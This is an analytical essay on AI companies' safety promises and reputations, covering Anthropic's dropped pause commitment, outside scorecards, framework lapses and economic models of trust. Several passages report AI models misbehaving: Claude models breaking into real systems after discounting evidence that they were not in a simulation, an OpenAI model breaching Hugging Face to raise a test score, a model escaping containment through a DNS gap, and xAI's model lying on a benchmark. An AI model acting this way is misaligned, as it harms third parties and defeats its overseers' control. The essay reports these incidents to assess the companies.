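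Karnofsky denies that getting companies to pause on their own was ever a core goal. He says the goals were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of these needed an unbreakable promise. He expected companies to meet their standards in large part because missing a standard they had publicly associated with safety would be embarrassing. He credits the policy with one partial success, which was getting Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took the cooperation of many teams with other priorities.

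Karnofsky objects to rigid promises mainly because they can bind a company to the wrong act. People generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect future models from theft by states. Its leaders thought that models requiring this protection might well arrive within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to have it ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He thinks a unilateral pause would encourage competitors who are close behind and make Anthropic look alarmist.

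Anthropic could not easily prove such critics wrong, because of what Karnofsky calls a grey zone, where tests can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous. In biology, for example, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But longer laboratory studies have been inconclusive, and more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

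In the remarks to *Time* that Mowshowitz quotes, Kaplan also said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, and denied that the company was making a U-turn. The denial is hard to accept. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to pause unless it invoked an exception, and it now says it cannot make that promise alone. *Time* reported that Anthropic was dropping the policy's central pledge.

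Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

### What staff told outsiders

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, also thinks Anthropic was right to drop the promise. He calls the old policy obviously unworkable and says the company should never have published it. He objects to what its staff told people while it was in force.

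In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. When he objected that nobody could provide that protection and that Anthropic would weaken the requirement rather than pause, many told him he didn't understand computer security.

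Those conversations were private, but one written exchange is public. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had only been explaining the policy as written, not claiming it would never change. Habryka compares this to a website that assures a worried user it has committed never to share her private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

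Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks Habryka took the exchange with Hubinger out of context but accepts much of the general charge. Thomas writes that in 2023 and 2024, much of the original text and many employees' statements presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they look in version 3. He says this reflected "pretty poor judgement", including his own. His admission is better evidence than the critics' memories, because he had no obvious reason to make it if it were untrue. Both he and Habryka say Karnofsky was consistent throughout.

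Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argues that breaking a promise does harm even when there are good reasons to break it. He expects other companies to be less willing to make sacrifices for safety because the old policy failed. He also wants Anthropic to stop saying it is "committed" to things it only intends to do.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser promise is worse. Mowshowitz answers that people's anger was what made the promises damaging to break. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's position, which relies on embarrassment to make companies meet their targets. If outsiders treat every well-explained retreat as routine, companies will feel little embarrassment. Outsiders also often cannot judge the merits, because much of the evidence is inside the company.

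### The earlier dispute about the frontier

Some of Anthropic's critics felt they had been through this before. Ruben Bloom recalls employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, and offering this as a reason to worry less about their working there. By early 2026, in Mowshowitz's judgement, Anthropic's models clearly were the frontier, and people who complained were told that the company had never promised not to push it.

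Mowshowitz concedes that this may be true and that the message may have grown stronger as people passed it on. But he believes Anthropic knew people were making major decisions based on it, and he has seen no sign that anyone there corrected them. In late 2026, Amodei acknowledged a "real tension" in the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

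People seem to have read too much into a promise here, but much of the evidence is from private conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the misunderstanding came from Anthropic. This affects how to view the later dispute. Habryka recalls that when he asked employees about the frontier, they told him that the Responsible Scaling Policy, unlike any vague promises on that subject, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. If he remembers this correctly, they already knew how easily people could misread the company and still offered the policy as a firmer commitment.

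### Applying the four tests to the rewrite

#### Did people rely on the promise?

Many people believed Anthropic's policy was firm, as Karnofsky, Thomas, and Williams and Freund all accept. It is less clear how much people relied on it. A commenter called aysja says people made career decisions because of it. Habryka says some people argued for beating China to powerful AI on the assumption that Anthropic would keep its models safe from Chinese hackers. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans as a result. Another commenter, who had often discussed AI security with people in funding and policy, had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy.

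The test is probably met for some staff and supporters. One could find out how many by asking people who joined Anthropic between late 2023 and early 2026 what they had understood the policy to mean and which other offers they had turned down.

#### Did Anthropic gain?

Thomas agrees that the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though he thinks talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He doesn't say that the pause commitment was one of these practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in.

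Anthropic spent a good deal on the safeguards that the policy required, but people were right to believe in those. The relevant gain is what Anthropic got from their mistaken belief that it was firmly committed to pausing. One test is whether noticeably fewer researchers would have joined if the policy had said that Anthropic intended to pause but might change its mind. Some would probably have gone elsewhere. The company's recruitment records and investor presentations could show whether it used the promise to pause as a selling point.

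#### Did its conduct fall short?

This is the most disputed test. Karnofsky says that Anthropic has not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, and none of the critics has shown that it trained or released a model without safeguards that the old policy demanded. But there was at least one close call. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Mowshowitz thinks that by then Anthropic was mostly relying on whether its own arguments seemed reasonable to it.

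If intentions count, as they do for the insurer, the critics have a stronger case. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If Anthropic's leaders already believed this while the promise was in force, they were offering less than people thought. Their private messages about pausing would be the best evidence. An outside reviewer could also apply the old thresholds to the models Anthropic has released since February 2026 to see whether the old policy would have stopped any of them.

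#### Did it know, and let the belief stand?

Thomas says that from January 2025 many employees could read early discussions of something like version 3, and Karnofsky began pushing for it that February. Anthropic then published two minor updates, in March and May 2025, that kept the pause commitment. For about a year, insiders knew the commitment was in doubt while most outsiders did not.

It is uncertain whether the leadership had decided on the change long before announcing it, since companies debate many changes they never make, and Mowshowitz has confirmation that the board approved this one only "very recently". Board minutes from 2025 and early 2026 would help to settle that. But Anthropic could have told people that the promise was less firm than they thought before it had decided anything. A sentence in either update would have been enough, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic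 failed to correct the impression. The test is therefore met for the belief that Anthropic could not back out of the promise, though it remains disputed for the belief that Anthropic still meant to keep it.

Anthropic changed its policy openly when it rewrote it. The more serious charge is that for a year or more beforehand, the company probably benefited from a belief it had reason to know was exaggerated.

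#### What Anthropic has done since

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where its policy did not require it. The policy's current version adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. In November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The delay gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down without having committed to do so beforehand.

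The six-week delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a pause were very expensive, since its shares rose by about 7% on the news. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Six weeks probably falls short of that. People also used to think they had some idea in advance of when the company would stop, and a voluntary delay cannot replace that. After some earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

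### Does punishing open changes encourage secret ones?

When a company announces a change to its safety policy, staff can leave, customers can renegotiate and governments can reconsider what they let companies decide for themselves. A secret breach gives them no chance to respond, so it would be a mistake to punish an announced change as harshly. A reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that critics were perversely punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously.

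But if open changes cost nothing, a company could make impressive promises, enjoy the benefits and withdraw them politely when they became expensive. Let $G$ be what a company gains from people's belief in a promise and $A$ what it loses by announcing that it will no longer keep it. Let $D$ be what it loses if outsiders discover that it secretly stopped keeping it, and $q$ the chance that they do. Empty promises don't pay if $A$ is at least $G$. Announcing is no worse for the company than secrecy if $A$ is at most $qD$. Outsiders should therefore aim for

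$$G \;\le\; A \;\le\; qD.$$

Suppose a promise brings in $60 million, and discovery of a secret breach would cost the company $500 million. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected cost of secrecy, $qD$, is $100 million. An announced change should therefore cost more than $60 million, to deter empty promises, but less than $100 million, so that the company doesn't gain by hiding it. If angry critics raise the cost to $150 million, the company does better by hiding the change. If the chance of discovery is only one in ten, $qD$ falls to $50 million, and any penalty large enough to deter empty promises makes secrecy cheaper. The remedy in that case is better checking, which makes discovery more likely.

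The chance of discovery may well be that low for AI companies. Anthropic could not have secretly deleted the pause commitment from a public document, but it could have given in to the pressure Karnofsky described and judged more leniently whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic says it could also have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, and that it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Either would have left the written promise in place, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing.

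Companies may also respond to criticism by promising less. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat revisions this way. Such a policy would have done less good, since Anthropic credits the one it adopted with stronger safeguards and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But it would also have kept people from planning around a pause that was never likely. Williams and Freund have the opposite worry, that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing anything comparable to its Risk Reports.

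One way to reduce the conflict is to base the penalty on how long a company knew that people were mistaken, not on its change of policy. A company that corrected an exaggerated belief within a month would lose little. One that waited a year would lose more, but it would also have gained more in that time, so the penalty would roughly rise with $G$. By this standard, Anthropic deserves credit for dropping the promise before it had to choose whether to keep it, and blame for what it let people believe until then.

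## What AI companies have done to their safety reputations since 2023

Anthropic's pause commitment is one of many safety promises AI companies have made in recent years. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up any way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

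### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from the outside whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws, and looked for evidence in what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

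The average company scored 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for first place at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. The average score for this was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway.

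These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent security that it never described in public would score zero for security, though Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy about security is sensible. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

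OpenAI got the points for testing its models internally and with outside help. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of the model GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out press reports and leaks, partly to treat all the companies alike, so the *Post*'s report could not affect OpenAI's score.

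Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer he thought most companies had technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. The promise to reward people for reporting flaws was so vague that a company could exclude many of its models' flaws from the scheme and still arguably comply.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also grades companies' practices. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

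| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI narrowly missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, and one chapter of the Index still gives it that grade. The reviewers had more serious complaints about xAI. They cited reports that people had used its model Grok to produce sexual images on a large scale, some of minors, and found "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous abilities. But xAI had not returned the institute's questionnaire, for the first time since the first edition, so the reviewers had less information about it than before.

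The Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, much like the exception Anthropic wrote into its policy in October 2024. The reviewer also said that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. When four rivals loosen the same kind of promise, each probably loses less by it, because a disappointed customer or researcher has no stricter company to go to.

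#### Who does the grading

The institute is a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Most of its money came from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Companies do not pay it for their grades, so it avoids one obvious conflict of interest. But it has strong views on AI policy and chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. One of the reviewers runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

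Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own interests, such as whether a company answered its questionnaire. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that tested its models thoroughly but opposed the ban could lose marks for its opinion. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed.

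A bigger problem is that the institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true, so a developer that lied consistently about its testing could get a good grade. Like the study of the White House commitments, the Index is useful for comparing what companies have promised and disclosed. It cannot detect a company that secretly does less than it claims, which is the most serious way to spend a reputation.

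### Lapses at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta

Outsiders have caught some companies by comparing their documents with one another. The Midas Project found most of these cases, and Gallagher summarises its findings.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it had classed as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework called for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

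OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI employee Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it released the model on the assumption that the model could not work on its own for long periods, which OpenAI said it had no robust way to test.

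Google's framework requires new tests after "a material increase in performance", but the company relied on tests of an older model when it released Deep Think that same month. Deep Think scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for the older model, which appears to be a material increase. Google said it had run additional tests but did not point to a published report of them when the Midas Project asked about new testing.

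xAI broke an unusually clear rule. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the rule did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

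The White House commitments explicitly mention testing whether a model can copy itself, and Stein-Perlman said in 2024 that Meta did not appear to do this. A spokesperson told Transformer that Meta did not test for this specifically but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own. That could be seen as an earlier step towards self-copying, which makes it a reasonable partial substitute for the test described in the commitment. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former insider. Such agreements matter for reputation because they make outsiders less likely to discover other lapses.

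Gallagher does not estimate how much money any of these companies gained. The main benefit was probably time. Google gained a week if it would otherwise have held Deep Think back until it published the safety report on its newer model. xAI avoided withholding or retraining a product. Meta presumably saved the cost of one more kind of test, a trivial sum for a company of its size.

It is also unclear how much trust each company had to exploit. Few people were probably relying on xAI to be careful, since reviewers had given it a D even before its latest decline. xAI looks more like the firms in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model that stop investing in quality because they have little reputation to lose. OpenAI and Google had more reputation to lose, and both at least claimed to have followed their rules.

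Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and also drew criticism for how it complied with California's safety law. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, so the law does not hold Anthropic to its better-known voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than that policy because it sorts risks into levels without attaching binding safeguards to them.

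#### Lapses that leave no trace

A list of known lapses can be unfair to companies that make precise promises, because a company can keep a clean record by promising nothing specific. Outsiders could catch xAI in a lapse because it had published a number. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no safety framework that they could be caught breaking.

The Midas Project can also find only lapses that leave a public trace. If managers shorten a test and the safety report still reads the same, nobody outside will notice. Four known lapses would suggest about sixteen unknown ones if outsiders discover one lapse in five, but only about one if they discover four in five. Nobody knows the true rate for AI companies, so the number of known lapses is weak evidence of how common lapses are.

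### What makes a costly act convincing

AI companies have also turned down business, disclosed embarrassing incidents and delayed their own work. An expensive act is good evidence of sincerity only if a careless company would have found it too expensive to copy, though people often treat the expense alone as proof. Economists call an act that careless companies wouldn't copy for this reason a costly signal, an idea Michael Spence formalised in 1973.

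Let $B$ be what a company gains if people think it is careful, $K_1$ what the act costs a careful company and $K_0$ what it costs a careless one. The act separates the two if

$$K_1 \;\le\; B \;<\; K_0.$$

Suppose looking careful is worth $60 million to a company. If a month's delay costs any company $40 million, careful and careless companies will both delay, and outsiders learn nothing from it. Helping inspectors might cost either kind of company $5 million, but a careless one would lose another $200 million because of what the inspectors found, so only a careful company would invite them.

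Real delays are slightly more informative. A careful company wants the extra time for safety work, so it gets something in return for its $40 million. But a delay also costs little for a company that has other reasons to wait, and outsiders rarely know whether a company has such reasons.

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply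 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is probably the most convincing costly act on record. A company that cared only about income would have had good reason to accept them, and xAI has committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints". Anthropic could not control the government's response, and it did not give way when that response was severe. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will take a loss to keep to a limit it has stated, but much weaker evidence about how carefully it tests its models.

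Anthropic's limits are also narrower than some admirers may think, and the refusal did not mean that the company keeps its models out of lethal operations. The Index lists Anthropic among four companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. When journalists pressed Amodei on the company's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

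#### Disclosing break-ins

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Although Anthropic could have blamed the error alone, it judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had misbehaved, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

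A careless company would have less reason to publish such a verdict, since it might well make customers hesitate to give Claude access to anything important. But disclosing the break-in probably did Anthropic less harm than it might seem. The owners of the affected systems could have gone public, and companies usually do better to report a problem before somebody else does. Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), so Anthropic's admission did not set it apart from its rivals and is less informative than its criticism of its own models.

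### Pauses and delays

#### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

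OpenAI explained its slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was pausing training of its most advanced models and moving resources to safety. This is some evidence that the framework affected what OpenAI did. The effect on sales was brief, though, since Astra was on the market by 11 September.

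Early that month, Adler told Fortune that companies needed to spend the time they gained on serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address directory. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

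Even a careless company might have stopped to fix the leak, because an escaped model can damage other people's systems and expose its developer to lawsuits. If the new controls work as OpenAI describes, they are better evidence of care than the eleven days it lost by stopping.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that Altman was discussing a joint pause with rivals just as OpenAI was running short of computing power. So many people were using Astra that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If OpenAI could switch some computers from training to serving customers, a pause would have hurt it less than usual. The timing doesn't prove this was the motive, especially since the September pause followed an actual escape.

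#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay in November followed no such incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

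The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will achieve little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model predicts the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic has postponed one training run, but the rest of its research continues, so most of the six weeks is not lost.

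Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the training delay. If the wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It explains that during the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse.

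The two-to-three-day figure measures how much the world gains from the delay, not how much Anthropic gives up, and a company could in principle give up a lot and achieve nothing. But if the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress, the company probably doesn't lose much of its lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Neither company said how much in those acknowledgements, and investors did not seem alarmed.

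One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle. A third said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. If so, that may be the bigger sacrifice, because those researchers are no longer helping the company keep its lead. Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision would show whether it had planned to start in November.

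Outside evaluators could look at that schedule. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. This is the closest of Anthropic's voluntary steps to the invented example of the inspectors, because it hurts a company far more if it has something to hide. How much it proves depends on what the evaluators may see and publish, and on whether Anthropic can dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

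#### Motives

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a good part of its lead, for the sake of its mission. But when Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he did not think the call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". The delay in November is some evidence against this, but it lasted only six weeks.

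Another of StanislavKrym's readers defended Amodei with what amounts to the no-cheating condition. The reader argued that a fake pause would throw away people's trust in Anthropic for a very minor gain, and so did not expect one unless superintelligence was less than a few months away. This is a good reason to believe the announcement, but it is not evidence of Amodei's sincerity, because a company that cared only about winning would also behave well until a lapse would gain it the most. While cheating would gain a company little, outsiders cannot tell from its conduct whether it is sincere. They would learn more from what it gave up when a few weeks could decide the race.

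### Buying trust with other people's money

Klein and Leffler argued that an expensive advertising campaign can reassure customers, because a company can earn the money back only by keeping their trust. In *Don't let people buy credit with borrowed funds*, Oliver Habryka describes how this can go wrong. A person who controls other people's money spends some of it on looking trustworthy. This attracts more money, some of which they spend on looking even more trustworthy, until a shock makes people look closely and the scheme collapses.

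One of his examples is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that advertised itself heavily as the trustworthy one. Customers deposited more money, and FTX used part of it to cover losses and pay for more marketing. When cryptocurrency prices fell and customers tried to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them. Suppose an exchange spends $1 million of its customers' deposits on advertising and attracts $3 million in new deposits. It then holds $2 million more than before but owes $3 million more. Each round makes the exchange look bigger and safer but leaves it less able to repay its customers.

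Habryka accepts marketing in general. An advertisement that tells people about a useful product helps both buyer and seller, and an exchange may advertise its safety with the fees it earns. Habryka objects when a company spends the deposits themselves and gets only a better image in return.

AI developers also run largely on other people's money, and many of their staff join because they believe in the company. A developer could spend some of its funds on celebrated research or flattering partnerships and use the goodwill to attract more investors and researchers, without testing its own models any better. The comparison with FTX has limits. Investors in an AI company know that it will spend their money, whereas FTX's customers thought theirs was being kept safe. Safety research can also make models safer, and people are right to value it when it does. To tell the difference, one would need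 to find out whether the company's own models and practices would be any worse without the spending.

Habryka's warning signs include a rapid rise in spending on public relations and an unusual number of awards for being trustworthy. He thinks organisations that try very hard to look trustworthy often have nothing else to sell. That does not fit Anthropic or OpenAI, whose customers pay billions of dollars for models they find useful. He also warns against alliances in which two organisations agree to praise each other, because they leave everyone who relies on their word worse informed. Such alliances could easily form in AI safety, a small field where researchers often depend for access, jobs or funding on the developers they assess.

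A commenter on Habryka's essay suggests checking whether anyone has bribed the evaluators. Open bribery is probably rare, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limited the independence of outside testing. A paid tester may be honest, but if the developer chooses the tester and can hire a different one next time, the tester has a reason to be lenient. The developer can then end up paying for a good report without making its model safe.

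## How fast a reputation should fade

People may still trust a developer because of safety research it published three years ago, even though it has released several new models since. They may also have forgotten a promise it broke last spring. Decay of credit is the fading of past good conduct from a reputation, and decay of blame is the fading of past bad conduct. A single breach can also suddenly destroy trust that took years to earn.

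Rating bodies and large customers can decide how long to count each kind of evidence. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate the effects of that decision. They do not estimate how quickly any AI developer's reputation fades.

### The cost of a lapse when blame fades

Take the developer that earns a premium of 50 a year (in millions of dollars), has a discount rate of 10% and could gain 100 by skipping its safety tests. Suppose that discovery is certain and at first costs it the whole premium. If customers never forgive, the lapse costs 500. Now let $d$ be the share of the remaining penalty that disappears each year. At $d = 0.4$, the company loses 50 in the first year, 30 in the second and 18 in the third. In general, the losses are worth

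$$\frac{\pi}{1+r} + \frac{\pi(1-d)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{\pi(1-d)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{\pi}{r+d}$$

today. If discovery is uncertain and the initial loss is only partial, the no-cheating condition becomes

$$s \;\le\; \frac{q\,L\,\pi}{r+d}.$$

At $d = 0.4$, the lapse costs the company 100 instead of 500, which is exactly what the company gains from it. Even at $d = 0.1$, when customers still hold half of the lapse against the company after six and a half years, it costs only 250. Because $d$ adds to $r$, forgiving customers weaken the incentive in the same way as impatient managers.

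Blame can also fade so quickly that reputation has no effect. Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, models word of mouth in which a new customer hears about the latest sale with probability $\lambda$, about the sale before that with probability $\lambda^2$, and so on. If cheating always pays in a single sale, then below a certain value of $\lambda$ the company behaves as though it had no reputation. For a very patient company, this happens when each customer's experience reaches, on average, no more than half of one later customer, meaning $\lambda$ is at most one third. Sperisen suggests that many real word-of-mouth markets may be like this. News about AI companies travels further than word of mouth about a local garage, but it deters carelessness only if people remember it when they choose a supplier.

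### The cost of a lapse when credit fades

Suppose a rating body gives the developer a score and revises it once a year. The new score is $1-w$ times the old one plus $w$ times a mark for the latest year's conduct, so a high $w$ means that recent conduct counts for a lot. If the company does one point worse than usual for a single year, its score drops by $w$, and the gap then shrinks by a share $w$ every year. Its discounted loss is

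$$\frac{w}{1+r} + \frac{w(1-w)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{w(1-w)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{w}{r+w}$$

point-years, where a point-year is the loss of one point for one year. At a discount rate of 10%, a lapse costs 0.33 point-years if $w$ is 0.05 and 0.83 if $w$ is 0.5.

Without discounting, the company would lose one point-year from the lapse at any weight. A slow-moving score spreads the loss over decades, and the company cares little about the later years. The difference is larger for a company in a race. At a discount rate of 50%, it loses 0.09 point-years from the same lapse with the slow score and 0.5 with the fast one. A long good record therefore gives the most protection to the companies most tempted to cut corners.

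But a fast-moving score also recovers quickly. With a weight of 0.5, it regains seven-eighths of what it lost within three years. No single weight can make the score fall quickly and recover slowly, so the rating body needs two. If the score falls with a weight of 0.5 but recovers with a weight of 0.05, the loss from the lapse is $0.5/(0.1 + 0.05)$, or 3.3 point-years. That is four times the loss with a single weight of 0.5 and ten times the loss with a single weight of 0.05.

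On these figures, credit for safety successes should fade quickly, and blame for lapses should fade slowly. A new lapse should hurt a company's reputation almost as much even if it has old successes, and most of the damage should outlast a few good months.

### Why long records wear out and short ones invite exploitation

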